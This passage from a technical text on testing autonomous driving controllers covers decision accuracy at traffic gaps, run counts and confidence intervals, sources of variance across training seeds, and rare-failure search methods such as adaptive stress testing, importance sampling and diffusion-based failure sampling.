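| BridgeDrive | 71.8 | 0.26 (0.18–0.35) | 0 of 12 | 3 of 29 |

BridgeDrive has a driving score of 71.8 but a decision accuracy of only 0.26. It never stops at a blocked width, and it passes cleanly in only 21 of the 40 runs in which it should go. TF++ stops at every blocked width, yet has the lowest driving score. On the blocked widths, SimLingo averages 52.2 points for driving on with contact, while the controllers that always stop average between 37.8 and 40.6. Driving on with contact does not always score higher than stopping, since BridgeDrive averages only 36.1 on these widths.

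The left turns are more worrying. TF++ and HiP-AD almost always stop for parked cars, but they never wait when a gap in traffic is too short. Stopping for a visible obstacle is therefore poor evidence that a controller can judge a gap in moving traffic. TFv6 waits more often than any other learned controller, but in only 6 of 29 cases.

The boundaries in these families are also less certain. When Bulat and colleagues vary the speed of the traffic, TFv6's competence boundary is 2.87 seconds, with an interval from 1.54 to 6.61 seconds. The interval is wide because TFv6 collides at long gaps as well as short ones. A logistic curve assumes that success becomes steadily more likely as the gap grows. If that assumption is wrong, x* is not a meaningful threshold, and the tester should show the results at each gap.

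Decision accuracy can hide changes too. Bulat and colleagues used the same method to test a warehouse robot before and after further training its whole network. Its average accuracy rose from 0.34 to 0.50 because it now passed through every usable gap without contact. But in the family kept out of that training, the robot had stopped at all 15 blocked gaps before the training and drove into all of them afterward. Studies should therefore report the two halves of the formula separately, beside their average.

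### How far the boundary results extend

The labels depend on the declared safety margins. When Bulat and colleagues changed the time margin from 0 to 1 second and, separately, counted a 2.07-metre corridor as passable, the expert and TFv6 still ranked highest and SimLingo and BridgeDrive lowest, but the controllers in the middle changed order. Even the expert waited at fewer than half of the short gaps, so some of those labels may be strict.

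The crossing time also assumes full acceleration, at 7.04 m/s². A controller that accelerates gently might be right to wait at a gap labelled usable, but waiting would lower its measured accuracy. This did not affect these results, because every controller went at every usable gap. Measuring each controller's own crossing time first, as Li and colleagues do, would avoid the problem.

The accuracy figures come from only three families, with three seeds per variant. More runs would help, but testing all seven controllers already takes about 220 hours on one graphics processor. The expert is a hand-written reference, and the six learned controllers were not selected to represent reinforcement learning. TFv6 and BridgeDrive, for example, learned from the expert's demonstrations. A controller trained by reinforcement learning on left turns would have collided after bad decisions in training and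 might wait more often, but this study provides no evidence on that. The method should extend to such controllers more readily than the findings, because it requires only the outcomes of runs.

### One complete measurement of the left turn

For the left turn without a protecting signal, a tester could combine a sweep of the gap with a sweep of the noise. The figures below are one possible design for a deterministic controller without memory:

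| Part of the test | Choice |
|---|---|
| Varied factor | Gap to the oncoming car: 3.0 to 7.0 s in steps of 0.5 s, or 45 to 105 m at 15 m/s |
| Disturbance | Gaussian error in the measured distance, with σ = 0, 2.5, 5 or 7.5 m |
| Persistence | A new error at every step, or one error for the whole run |
| Held fixed | Trained network, start from standstill, oncoming speed, road grip and time step |
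| Seeds | The same 20 for every combination |
| Total | 9 gaps × 7 noise conditions × 20 seeds = 1,260 runs |

There are seven noise conditions because persistence makes no difference when σ is zero. Before the sweep, the tester runs the controller on an empty road and measures how long it takes to clear the oncoming lane. If it takes 4 seconds and the declared margin is half a second, the correct decision is to wait at gaps of 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0 seconds and to go at gaps of 4.5 seconds or more. The tester should check the actual arrival times in each run, because the simulator may not reproduce the intended gap exactly.

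At every step, the program records the true observation, the noisy one and the controller's action for each. Only the action based on the noisy observation moves the car. These records give the action change and, while the car is at the line, the flip rate in each direction.

For each run, the program records whether the ego vehicle entered the oncoming lane before the other car had passed, whether the two cars touched, the minimum distance between them and the time taken to complete the turn. It also records the time between the ego vehicle leaving the lane and the other car arriving. With 20 runs per combination, the average of the worst tenth of these time margins uses only two runs, so it is a warning sign and not a precise estimate.

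The tester then plots commitment and competence against the gap for each noise condition, and the collision rate against σ for each gap. Suppose the earlier example controller, which goes when its estimate exceeds 5 seconds, takes ten measurements a second, and σ is 7.5 metres, or half a second of travel. With a constant error, the commitment boundary should stay at 5.0 seconds, but the curve should become less steep. With a new error at every step, the repeated measurements should move the boundary to about 4.6 seconds.

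The 20 runs without noise at each gap should be identical, so any differences come from the simulator and show how much variation would remain with perfect sensors. A first sweep should keep the oncoming car at constant speed, since a driver who brakes for the ego vehicle would turn some wrong decisions into clean passes. The tester can then repeat the sweep with several driver models, and with controllers from several training runs, to find out whether the boundary is typical of the training method or specific to one trained network.

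## How many runs a result needs and how to separate sources of variation

The left-turn sweep has 20 runs for each combination of gap and noise. If the ego vehicle never collides in those 20 runs, its true failure probability at that combination could still be as high as 14%. Each run is one draw from a distribution, so a failure rate needs an interval, which narrows as runs are added. The interval reflects only the sources of variation that differ between runs, so thousands of runs with one trained controller provide almost no information about the controller that the same training code would produce with another seed.

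### The interval around a failure rate

Suppose the runs are independent and each fails with probability p. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

```
upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n
```

For 100 runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure probability is about 3%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and plain sampling becomes impractical for probabilities near one in a million.

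The same calculation applies to a controller that never succeeds. In one of Bulat and colleagues' left-turn families, the learned controller HiP-AD made no clean crossing in six runs with a usable gap, but its true chance of a clean crossing could still be as high as 39%.

If some runs fail, the Wilson interval is a good choice, even for small samples. For k failures in n runs, its two ends are

```
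[ k + z²/2 ± z·√( k(n − k)/n + z²/4 ) ] / (n + z²),   with z = 1.96 for 95%
```

Five failures in 100 runs give a 95% Wilson interval of 2.2% to 11.2% for the failure rate, and ten failures give 5.5% to 17.4%. With 500 runs and the same observed failure rates, the intervals are 3.4% to 7.3% and 7.7% to 12.9%.

### Telling two controllers apart

Before comparing two controllers, a tester can calculate how many runs the comparison needs. The usual convention accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference that does not exist and asks for an 80% chance of detecting one that does, which statisticians call the power. For true failure rates p₁ and p₂, each controller needs about

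```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

runs. The first number in the formula comes from the 5% two-sided test and the second from the 80% power.

| True failure rates | Runs per controller |
|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | about 70 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 5% and 6% | about 8,100 |

Many published comparisons use far fewer runs. The drifting car described earlier succeeded in 80% of 100 simulated trials when trained without random disturbances and in 75% when trained with them. Detecting a true difference of that size would take about 1,100 trials per controller.

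### What thirty scenarios with ten runs each can detect

The check that Osikowicz and colleagues recommend, at least 30 scenarios with ten runs each, is instead meant to find flaky scenarios, so the relevant probability is p(x), the chance of failure on a rerun. If p(x) is 5%, all ten runs pass with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. A tester would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Ten runs are enough for strongly flaky scenarios, since at a p(x) of 20% they include at least one failure 89% of the time.

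Thirty scenarios are plenty for detecting flakiness as common as in CARLA, where more than two in five scenarios were flaky. In MetaDrive, the rate was 3 in 1,000, so a random sample of 30 would include no flaky scenarios 91% of the time. Osikowicz and colleagues present their numbers as a minimum and advise adding runs when the results vary a lot. If ten runs of a scenario produce seven different results, they suggest at least 14 runs.

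The same 300 runs give a poor estimate of the overall failure rate. Suppose the simulator is deterministic and the controller always fails in 10% of scenarios. Three hundred different scenarios, run once each, give a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. Thirty scenarios with ten runs each give 5.5 points, because nine of the ten runs in each scenario only repeat the first result.

### Four sources of variance

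A run's score can differ from the average because of the training run that produced the controller, the scenario, the environment seed (which fixes the intended noise and traffic) and the rerun. Let σ_T, σ_S, σ_E and σ_R be the standard deviations that these four sources add. Suppose a team tests n_T controllers in the same n_S scenarios, with the same n_E seeds in each scenario and n_R runs per seed. The variance of the overall average is then

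```
σ_T²/n_T + σ_S²/n_S + σ_E²/(n_S·n_E) + σ_R²/(n_T·n_S·n_E·n_R)
```

The formula leaves out interactions, such as only one controller having trouble with roundabouts. It still shows which part of the variance each kind of repetition reduces. For example, more reruns reduce only the last term.

*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a common design in CARLA, with three training seeds per configuration and nine evaluations of each trained network. Averaging the nine evaluations removes much of the simulator's variation, but the variation between training runs is still sampled with only three seeds.

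To estimate each variance component, a tester changes one source at a time. Repeating a run with everything fixed gives σ_R². Changing only the environment seed gives σ_E² + σ_R², and subtracting σ_R² leaves σ_E². *SUV* (2026) reports two of these measurements for a learned planner on NAVSIM, a benchmark in which recorded traffic does not react to the ego vehicle. Six evaluations of the same network gave the same score to two decimal places, so more reruns would not have helped. The standard deviation between scenes was about 18 points on a scale of 100, which gives a standard error of 0.16 points for the average over 12,146 scenes.

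### Robust methods and robust controllers

Suppose the standard deviation is 4 points between training runs and 10 points between episodes, where each episode is a new scenario with a new seed. Testing one controller over 500 episodes estimates the method's average score with a standard error of √(4² + 10²/500), or about 4.0. Splitting the 500 episodes equally among five separately trained controllers reduces the standard error to √(4²/5 + 10²/500), or about 1.8.

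| Design | Standard error for the method | Standard error for each controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 controller, 500 episodes | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 1 controller, 5,000 episodes | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| 5 controllers, 100 episodes each | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 20 controllers, 25 episodes each | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The two columns are for different questions. A researcher who claims that adversarial training makes controllers robust needs several training runs, because the claim is about a method. A developer about to put one particular network into a car needs to know about that network, so all the episodes should be spent testing it rather than others the code might have produced.

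Using the wrong column makes a result look more precise than it is. With one controller and 500 episodes, the variation between episodes gives a standard error of 0.4 points. That is too small by a factor of nine for a claim about the method, and the underestimate cannot be detected from the data because measuring how much training runs differ requires more than one controller.

A controller retrained after a software change is a new sample from the training process, so the old test results do not automatically apply to it. Even checkpoints of the same planner can differ. The three PlanT 2.0 checkpoints had decision accuracies from 0.47 to 0.56.

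### Why training runs differ

Randomness in training comes from the initial weights, exploration and, in many algorithms, the sampling of stored experience. Small differences grow because a slightly different controller drives into different situations and learns from them, which makes it differ further. Supervised training on a fixed dataset lacks this feedback.

Parallel arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU) can make runs diverge even when every seed is fixed, because the order of additions can vary between runs and affects rounding, as in a simulator.

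Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) measured these sources separately in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained networks to play the Atari game Breakout using deep Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action. They first made training fully repeatable, then reintroduced one source of randomness at a time and trained five networks for each source. Every network played from the same 100 starting positions.

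| Source left free | Standard deviation of the final score, relative to the mean |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Sampling of stored experience | 6.7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 12.4% |
| Exploration | 16.9% |
| Initial weights | 43.6% |

The result for GPU arithmetic is the most striking, because those five training runs differed only in rounding. The rounding took tens of thousands of steps to change any action. The ranking of the sources is much less certain. A standard deviation estimated from five networks can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so Nagarajan and colleagues could not establish that initial weights matter more than exploration. A sixth group, trained in a randomised version of the game, had a relative spread of 37.7%, mainly because its average score was so low. Its scores varied by fewer points than the GPU group's.

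Newer work on robots confirms that training can be made repeatable. *GzDRL* (2026) trains a simulated machine to hover by reinforcement learning in Gazebo, a robotics simulator. Five training runs with the same seed produced identical networks, while five with different seeds varied by 7% in final return. Fixing the seed helps with debugging, but it only reproduces one run and can't show whether that run was lucky.

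### Recent measurements on driving controllers

In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the most detailed recent figures for reinforcement-learned driving. They trained controllers in MetaDrive with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that penalises safety costs more heavily while the average cost is above a limit. In a second version, they added a small reward bonus from a fixed image-and-text network that scored how safe the rendered scene looked. Each trained controller drove 50 episodes in fixed traffic and always took its preferred action. A "catastrophe" is an episode whose cost exceeds four times the limit.

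| Setting | Training runs per method | Catastrophe rates, PPO-Lagrangian | Catastrophe rates with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 10–20% | 20–50% |
| Medium | 5 | 6–36% | 16–40% |
| Hard | 10 | 14–60% | 6–40% |

On Hard, which has the densest traffic and the largest map, the worst PPO-Lagrangian controller had four times as many catastrophes as the best, although both came from the same code. Chance in the 50 test episodes explains only part of this difference. The ten catastrophe rates have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, and independent episodes alone would produce about 6. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of roughly 11 points between training runs.

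Tetteh and Fleming also trained the version with the bonus a second time, using the same configuration. The average catastrophe rate changed by 7 to 8 points in each of the three settings. On Hard, the two sets of runs shared four seeds, and the rates on those seeds still differed by 11.5 points. One likely reason is that MetaDrive can draw new traffic at every reset regardless of the scenario seed. They switched this off for testing but not for training.

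These controllers may vary more than better-trained ones would, because each trained for only a million steps and all but one of the 36 had an average cost above the limit in the tests. The study measures variation in ordinary traffic rather than under sensor noise, where the spread could be larger or smaller.

Planners that did not learn by trial and error in closed loop can vary much less between training runs. The planner in *CLOVER* (2026) generates 64 candidate paths and picks one with a learned scorer, and its NAVSIM scores differed by less than a tenth of a point across three training runs. *MOVER* (2026) fine-tunes a planner that learned from an expert's driving. The fine-tuned planner's driving scores on the 220 CARLA routes of Bench2Drive were 95.8, 96.6 and 97.1 for three training seeds. However, averages over many scenes can hide larger differences in particular situations, so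 three controllers with similar total scores might not all wait for the same gap in traffic.

With few trials per controller, it is easy to mistake measurement noise for a difference in training. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tests for this with a robot arm that learns by imitation. Four versions of one network, trained on the same 50 demonstrations with different seeds, succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 attempts. At an average success rate of about one half, chance alone would give a standard deviation of 1.6 successes. The actual value is 2.9, so the training seed probably mattered. For another network in the same study, success counts varied across the four seeds no more than chance would predict.

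### Pairing controllers on the same seeds

Two controllers tested in the same scenarios with the same environment seeds meet the same difficult traffic, so neither gets an easier test. If their scores have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B and correlation r, the variance of the difference in one pair of runs is

```
σ_A² + σ_B² − 2·r·σ_A·σ_B
```

Pairing makes the comparison more precise when r is positive, has no effect when r is zero, and makes it less precise when r is negative.

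For passes and failures, only the pairs in which the controllers differ are informative. Let b be the share of pairs in which only the first controller fails and c the share in which only the second does. The required number of pairs is about 7.84·[b + c − (b − c)²]/(b − c)². For failure rates of 10% and 5%, this gives:

| Share of pairs in which both fail | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 5%: the better controller fails only where the other does | about 150 |
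| 3% | about 275 |
| 0.5%: the failures are unrelated | about 430 |

Unintended nondeterminism moves a comparison down this table. If a change in thread order makes an oncoming car arrive early in one controller's run, the other controller may never meet that car at that moment. Some benefit usually remains because a narrow gap is difficult in every rerun.

How much pairing runs by seed helps depends on when the runs diverge. Bulat and colleagues repeated one CARLA variant with a fixed seed and found that the runs matched exactly until a collision, so pairing would work there for any measure taken before the collision. In the larger CARLA study by Osikowicz and colleagues, runs diverged within three observations in nearly all scenarios, so runs with the same seed had little more in common than the general situation.

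Paired runs can also diverge in a deterministic simulator, because a seed fixes only the sequence of random numbers. If one controller waits longer at a junction and the traffic program draws an extra number for a new car, every later draw shifts. Nagarajan and colleagues avoided such shifts in training by giving each source of randomness its own generator. Driving tests can do the same for sensor noise, traffic and weather.

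Training and test selection should also use separate seeds. *DriveDNA* (2026), a benchmark for recognising people's driving styles, first used one seed both for training and for choosing the test drives. One model appeared to gain 1.16 units of log-likelihood, but it gained only 0.07 with the test drives held fixed, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from the choice of drives.

### Shared training seeds

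Some studies also pair controllers by training seed, which is harder to justify. The same seed may give two networks the same initial weights, but their experience diverges as soon as they act differently. In Tetteh and Fleming's results on Hard, the bonus lowers the average catastrophe rate from 31.6% to 19.4%. The standard error of the difference is 5.0 points if the two sets of ten controllers are treated as independent. Pairing them by seed raises it to 5.7, because the catastrophe rates of same-seed controllers happen to be slightly negatively correlated.

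In *MOVER*, by contrast, pairing reduces the standard error from 0.44 to 0.25 points. Its methods start from the same trained planner and share the simulator conditions, so the paired networks probably have more in common, though three pairs are too few to be sure. The average gain over a control version is 0.60 points, with a 95% interval from −0.47 to 1.67. The interval is wide because with three pairs it extends 4.3 standard errors to each side, compared with about 2 with many pairs. *MOVER* wins all three comparisons, but a two-sided sign test, which counts only wins and losses, cannot give a p-value below 0.25 with three pairs, so no result could reach the usual 5% threshold.

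### A cheap measurement that saves runs

A tester can sometimes sharpen a result for a single controller by using a second, cheaper measurement. *X4Val* (2026) estimates the closed-loop error of an imitation-learned planner with the help of its open-loop error, which needs no simulation. Let Y be the closed-loop result and Z the open-loop one. The corrected estimate is

```
average of Y − β·(average of Z in the simulated scenarios − average of Z in all scenarios)
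```

If the simulated scenarios are harder than usual in open loop, the correction lowers the estimate. With the best choice of β and a very large set of open-loop results, the variance is multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between Y and Z. At r = 0.7, this roughly halves the number of simulations needed for the same precision. The reduction would be small for failures that develop only through feedback, because open-loop error would hardly predict them.

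### Correlated runs

All the formulas for n runs assume independence, and driving data often violate it. Tetteh and Fleming have 500 test episodes for PPO-Lagrangian on Hard. If the episodes were independent, the average catastrophe rate would have a standard error of 2.1 points. But they come from only ten controllers, and the spread between those controllers gives a standard error of 4.1 points. For a claim about the method, the 500 episodes are equivalent to about 130 independent ones. Tetteh and Fleming therefore calculate their intervals for differences in rates by resampling whole training runs, not episodes.

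For groups of m equally correlated runs, with correlation ρ inside each group, the effective number of runs is

```
n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)
```

Even a small ρ matters when m is large. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.06, the divisor is almost 4.

Scenes that overlap in time cause the same problem. In an open-loop test, *MOVER* compares 18 predicted collisions with 29 among 15,357 checks. Treating the collisions as independent gives a p-value of 0.14. But the checks come from only 150 recorded scenes, and one predicted path can collide in several checks, so *MOVER* acknowledges that the evidence is weaker than that p-value implies.

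If a tester runs each of 30 scenarios ten times and enters all 300 results into a standard statistical test, the test will treat them as 300 separate scenarios. Averaging the ten results for each scenario first avoids this. *Language2Drive* (2026), which compares how driving models respond to different instructions in the same scene, similarly never counts retries or repeated requests as additional scenes.

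### Many comparisons and early stopping

With a 5% threshold, on average one comparison in twenty will show a difference by chance when none exists. Across twenty independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons.

A result from Bulat and colleagues shows how much the number of comparisons matters. They placed fourteen objects the same distance into the road and tested each with three seeds. The learned controller TFv6 refused to pass in 4 of the 42 runs, twice at a vending machine and twice at a plastic chair. If refusals fell at random, an object chosen in advance would have a 2% chance of receiving two or more, but the chance that at least one of the fourteen would is 28%. Two objects would receive two refusals each only 0.7% of the time. This suggests that the object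 may affect the decision, but Bulat and colleagues rightly ask for more runs before concluding that it does.

The improvement that Tetteh and Fleming found on Hard looks weaker after a similar correction. The controller with the bonus had a lower catastrophe rate for nine of ten seeds, which gives a p-value of 0.02 on a sign test. They compared the rates in four environments, so a Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0125, which this p-value does not meet. On Easy, the bonus made all three controllers worse.

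Choosing the best controller is also a multiple comparison. If five controllers are equally good and each score has a standard error of 1 point, the highest of the five scores will be about 1.2 points too high on average. Nagarajan and colleagues evaluated each network 80 times during training. In the group with different initial weights, the best score averaged 131 and the final score averaged 109. Some of that difference may be real, but some comes from picking the highest of 80 fluctuating scores. A developer can select the best controller and then test it again on new scenarios and seeds. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) follows this principle in CARLA by keeping its two test towns out of both training and the selection of saved networks.

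Stopping a test when the result looks good has a similar effect. Suppose two controllers are equally safe, and a team checks for a significant difference after each fifth of the planned runs, stopping as soon as it finds one. The chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. A threshold of about 1.6% at each of the five checks brings the overall chance back to 5%.

Restarting the count after a failure is worse. A controller that fails in 5% of runs has a 0.6% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. If a team makes an ineffective repair and restarts the count after every failure, it will take about 3,400 runs on average to get 100 clean runs in a row. Reported alone, those 100 runs would suggest a failure probability below 3%. The team should set the number of runs in advance and, after a repair, report the earlier failures with the new result.

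## Finding and estimating rare failures

A controller that fails in one left turn in 100,000 has a 97% chance of completing 3,000 random turns without a failure, but a fleet making a million such turns a day would still have about ten failures daily. Testers have two separate tasks when failures are this rare. They need to find a failing run for an engineer to study, and they need to estimate how often such runs occur under the stated distribution D of scenarios and disturbances. A method can be very good at finding failures without helping to estimate their probability.

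### The cost of plain sampling

Plain sampling, also called Monte Carlo sampling, draws every run from D and counts the failures. The standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of the true probability p, is

```
relative error = √( (1 − p) / (n·p) )
```

Estimating a failure probability p of 0.00001 with a relative error of 10% takes about ten million runs, of which about 100 fail. At five minutes per run, one machine would need 95 years. Greater precision also requires more runs. According to *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019), a relative error of 1% takes ten million runs even when p is 0.001.

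Collecting enough rare failures by repeated simulation is barely feasible, even with a simple simulator. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) simulated a car crossing a four-way intersection while a second car approached. They tested four scenarios, and the one with the rarest collisions needed 707 million runs to produce 1,028 of them. The four scenarios together took three weeks on a computer cluster.

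### Why a search's success rate is not a failure probability

In that study, the ego vehicle follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), and its measurements of the other car's position and velocity contain Gaussian errors. Wang and colleagues also trained a search program for each scenario to generate errors that cause collisions. This allows a direct comparison:

| The other car comes from | Collisions in plain sampling | Collisions in the search |
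|---|---|---|
| South (the ego vehicle's own road) | 1 in 688,000 | 21.3% |
| West | 1 in 46,000 | 0.9% |
| East | 1 in 10,800 | 1.6% |
| North | 1 in 1,300 | 0.5% |

Collisions with a car from the south are about 500 times rarer than with a car from the north, yet the search produced them 44 times as often. A search draws its runs from a distribution chosen to contain failures, so its success rate depends on how well the program has learned to cause them. Ranking the scenarios' danger by the last column would put the safest first and the most dangerous last.

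Even the failure rates from plain sampling do not apply to a real car, because Wang and colleagues chose the noise level to produce a reasonable number of failures.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure, and treats this search as a second reinforcement-learning problem. The controller under test stays fixed, unlike in adversarial training, and a separate agent learns to choose the disturbances. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, developed the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

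At each step, the agent picks a disturbance x_t, such as a measurement error or a pedestrian's acceleration. The simulator applies it and the controller responds. The agent then receives a reward:

```
during the run:                   log D(x_t)
at the end, after a failure:      a fixed bonus
at the end, without a failure:    −(distance by which the run missed a failure)
```

Taking logarithms turns the product of the probabilities into a sum, and reinforcement learning maximises a sum. The miss distance shows which harmless runs came close to a collision, so the agent can improve before it has caused one.

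Suppose a waiting car pulls out after either one distance error of 4σ or eight successive errors of 1σ. Compared with no error, the single large error lowers the log probability by 4²/2 = 8, and the eight small errors lower it by 8 × ½ = 4. The eight small errors are therefore e⁴, or about 55, times as likely, so the first line gives the agent a higher reward for finding them.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to driving. The agent controlled a pedestrian's acceleration at a crosswalk and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian. The car used a modified Intelligent Driver Model that ignored pedestrians not yet in the road, and the agent found collisions that depended on this flaw. Because Koren and colleagues knew that the controller was unsafe, their experiment shows that the method can find a known weakness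 but leaves open whether it will find unknown ones.

AST has three main weaknesses. It tends to find collisions that no driver could avoid, and to find the same type of collision repeatedly. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports both problems and reduces them by building knowledge of driving into the search. Early versions of AST also needed a new search for every starting situation. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) aims to correct this.

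The third weakness is the need for repeatability. When the simulator hides its internal state, Lee and colleagues' method returns to an earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there. This works only if the same seeds always produce the same state. In CARLA, where reruns often diverge within the first few observations, the replay could reach a different state, and the agent would attribute the outcome to disturbances that did not cause it.

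Lee and colleagues also describe a differential version, which runs two simulators in parallel and rewards failures that occur in one system but not in a baseline. For a reinforcement-learned controller, the baseline could be the previous trained network, so the search would look for situations that retraining had made worse.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling does estimate the failure probability. The tester draws runs from a second distribution Q, in which failures are more common, and corrects for the change with a weight:

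```
estimate of p = (1/n) · sum of w(x) over the failed runs
w(x) = D(x) / Q(x)
```

Suppose an oncoming driver runs the red light in one of every 10,000 left turns, and the ego vehicle collides in 10% of those turns and in no others. The true failure probability is then 0.00001. The tester makes the driver run the light in half of all simulated turns, so each turn where this happens has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Among 1,900 simulated turns, about 95 end in a collision, and the estimate is 95 × 0.0002/1,900 = 0.00001. Its relative standard error is 10%, which plain sampling would need ten million simulated turns to match.

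The estimate can also be badly wrong. Suppose the controller has a second fault, unknown to the tester, that causes a collision in one ordinary turn in 100,000. The true probability is now 0.00002. There is a 99% chance that none of the 950 ordinary turns in the sample results in a collision, in which case the estimate stays at half the true value and nothing in the data reveals the error. In the other 1% of cases, the sample contains a collision in an ordinary turn. This collision has a weight of about 2, which is 10,000 times that of the other collisions, and it raises the estimate to 0.00106, more than 50 times the true value.

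A tester can check for dominant weights by calculating the effective number of failures:

```
(sum of w)² / (sum of w²),   over the failed runs
```

With 95 equal weights, this is 95. Adding the one heavy run reduces it to about 1. A low value is a clear warning, but a high value does not guarantee that Q has reached every kind of failure.

Weights become more uneven as runs get longer, because a run's weight is the product of the weights at each step. If Q shifts a Gaussian error by half a standard deviation at each of 100 steps, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 5. A run whose log weight is one standard deviation above average then counts about 150 times as much as a typical run. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by letting Q depend on the current state. It also combines several versions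 of Q, since one version may miss some kinds of failure.

In theory, a perfect Q would reduce the error to zero, but *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) points out that constructing it requires the probability the tester is trying to estimate. Practical methods therefore improve Q in rounds. The cross-entropy method, for example, repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the most dangerous runs so far. Wang and colleagues tried this method with a Gaussian, and it produced no collisions in the south scenario.

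*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) relates estimating a trained controller's failure probability to reinforcement learning. If a failure counts as 1 and a safe ending as 0, the failure probability from a given state equals the average failure probability of the possible next states. This equation has the same form as the one for expected reward, so similar algorithms can learn the failure probability.

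Importance sampling is less affected by an unrepeatable simulator than AST is. Its weights correct only for the disturbances that the tester controls, and the simulator's own variation enters the average in its usual proportion. The estimate therefore includes failures that the simulator caused.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) aims for a varied collection of failures in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, train a diffusion model to produce whole sequences of disturbances:

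1. Draw sequences from D, run them and record how close each run came to a failure.
2. Train the network on these runs to generate a sequence for any requested closeness.
3. Set a threshold so that a fixed share of the runs, such as the closest half, falls below it.
4. Request sequences between the threshold and a failure, run them and add the results to the data.
5. Update the threshold, retrain on the runs below it and repeat until the threshold reaches a failure.

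In one test, Delecki and colleagues used a simulated Moon lander with a hand-written controller. After training, AST caused a failure in 91% of its runs and DiFS in 67%. To measure variety, they collected 1,000 failures by plain sampling and counted how many were close to a failure each method had generated, which was 3% for AST and 88% for DiFS. Comparing only the failure rates would therefore have favored AST, even though it found almost the same failure every time.

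DiFS can still miss whole groups of failures. When *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) applied it to an intersection, collisions with cars from the north soon dominated the training data, and the network missed collisions with cars from other directions. Wang and colleagues then used a separate network for each direction, but still covered only 43% of the known failures involving a car from the west.

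These coverage figures also depend on a large set of failures from plain sampling, which took two billion runs to collect for the lander. When failures are too rare for plain sampling to find, a tester cannot measure how much DiFS has missed. DiFS does not reweight its training runs by their probability under D, so the proportions in its output are approximate.

### Sensor noise in a commercial truck planner

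In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied AST and DiFS to a commercial self-driving truck system. They call this a first for both methods. Three of the authors work at Torc Robotics, which supported the study. The truck's planner, which was not trained by reinforcement learning, samples possible paths, selects among them using a hierarchy of rules and refines the result by numerical optimisation, with separate safety overrides.

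In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway. At every step, the test program adds an error, assumed to be Gaussian, to the position at which the truck perceives the nearest vehicle. The standard deviation along the road is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, or 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. The sideways standard deviation starts at 0.2 metres and grows slowly with lateral distance.

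| Source of the noise | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | No collisions |
| AST | 300 | Collisions in 94.6% |
| Same AST agent, cut-in distance 5 m longer | 100 | 100 collisions |
| Same AST agent, cut-in distance 5 m shorter | 100 | 100 collisions |
| DiFS | 300 | 9 collisions and 10 near misses |

The commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs, which puts an upper limit of about 0.15% on its failure probability under this noise. An IDM controller collided in 40.1% of its plain-sampling runs, so the commercial planner was far more robust to the noise.

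The 100 collisions in 100 runs show that the learned noise did not depend on one exact starting distance. But 5 metres is a modest change to the same manoeuvre, so the result provides little evidence about merges or junctions.

AST's high success rate does not measure danger on the road. When Warner and colleagues tuned the agent, its collision rate ranged from 3% to 100% depending on the training settings, with the planner and scenario unchanged. The average log probability of its noise was −2,870, compared with −1,491 for DiFS, whose collisions were about as likely as ordinary runs from plain sampling. AST therefore found much less likely failures than DiFS did here, although it is meant to find the most likely one.

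Warner and colleagues define a near miss as a run in which the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds without contact. They classify four of the nine DiFS collisions as unavoidable, because stopping in time would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², and attribute the other five to the planner. This division may undercount the planner's failures. On average, the required braking passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before contact, and by then almost any late reaction makes a collision unavoidable. The time to collision had fallen below 1.5 seconds about two seconds earlier.

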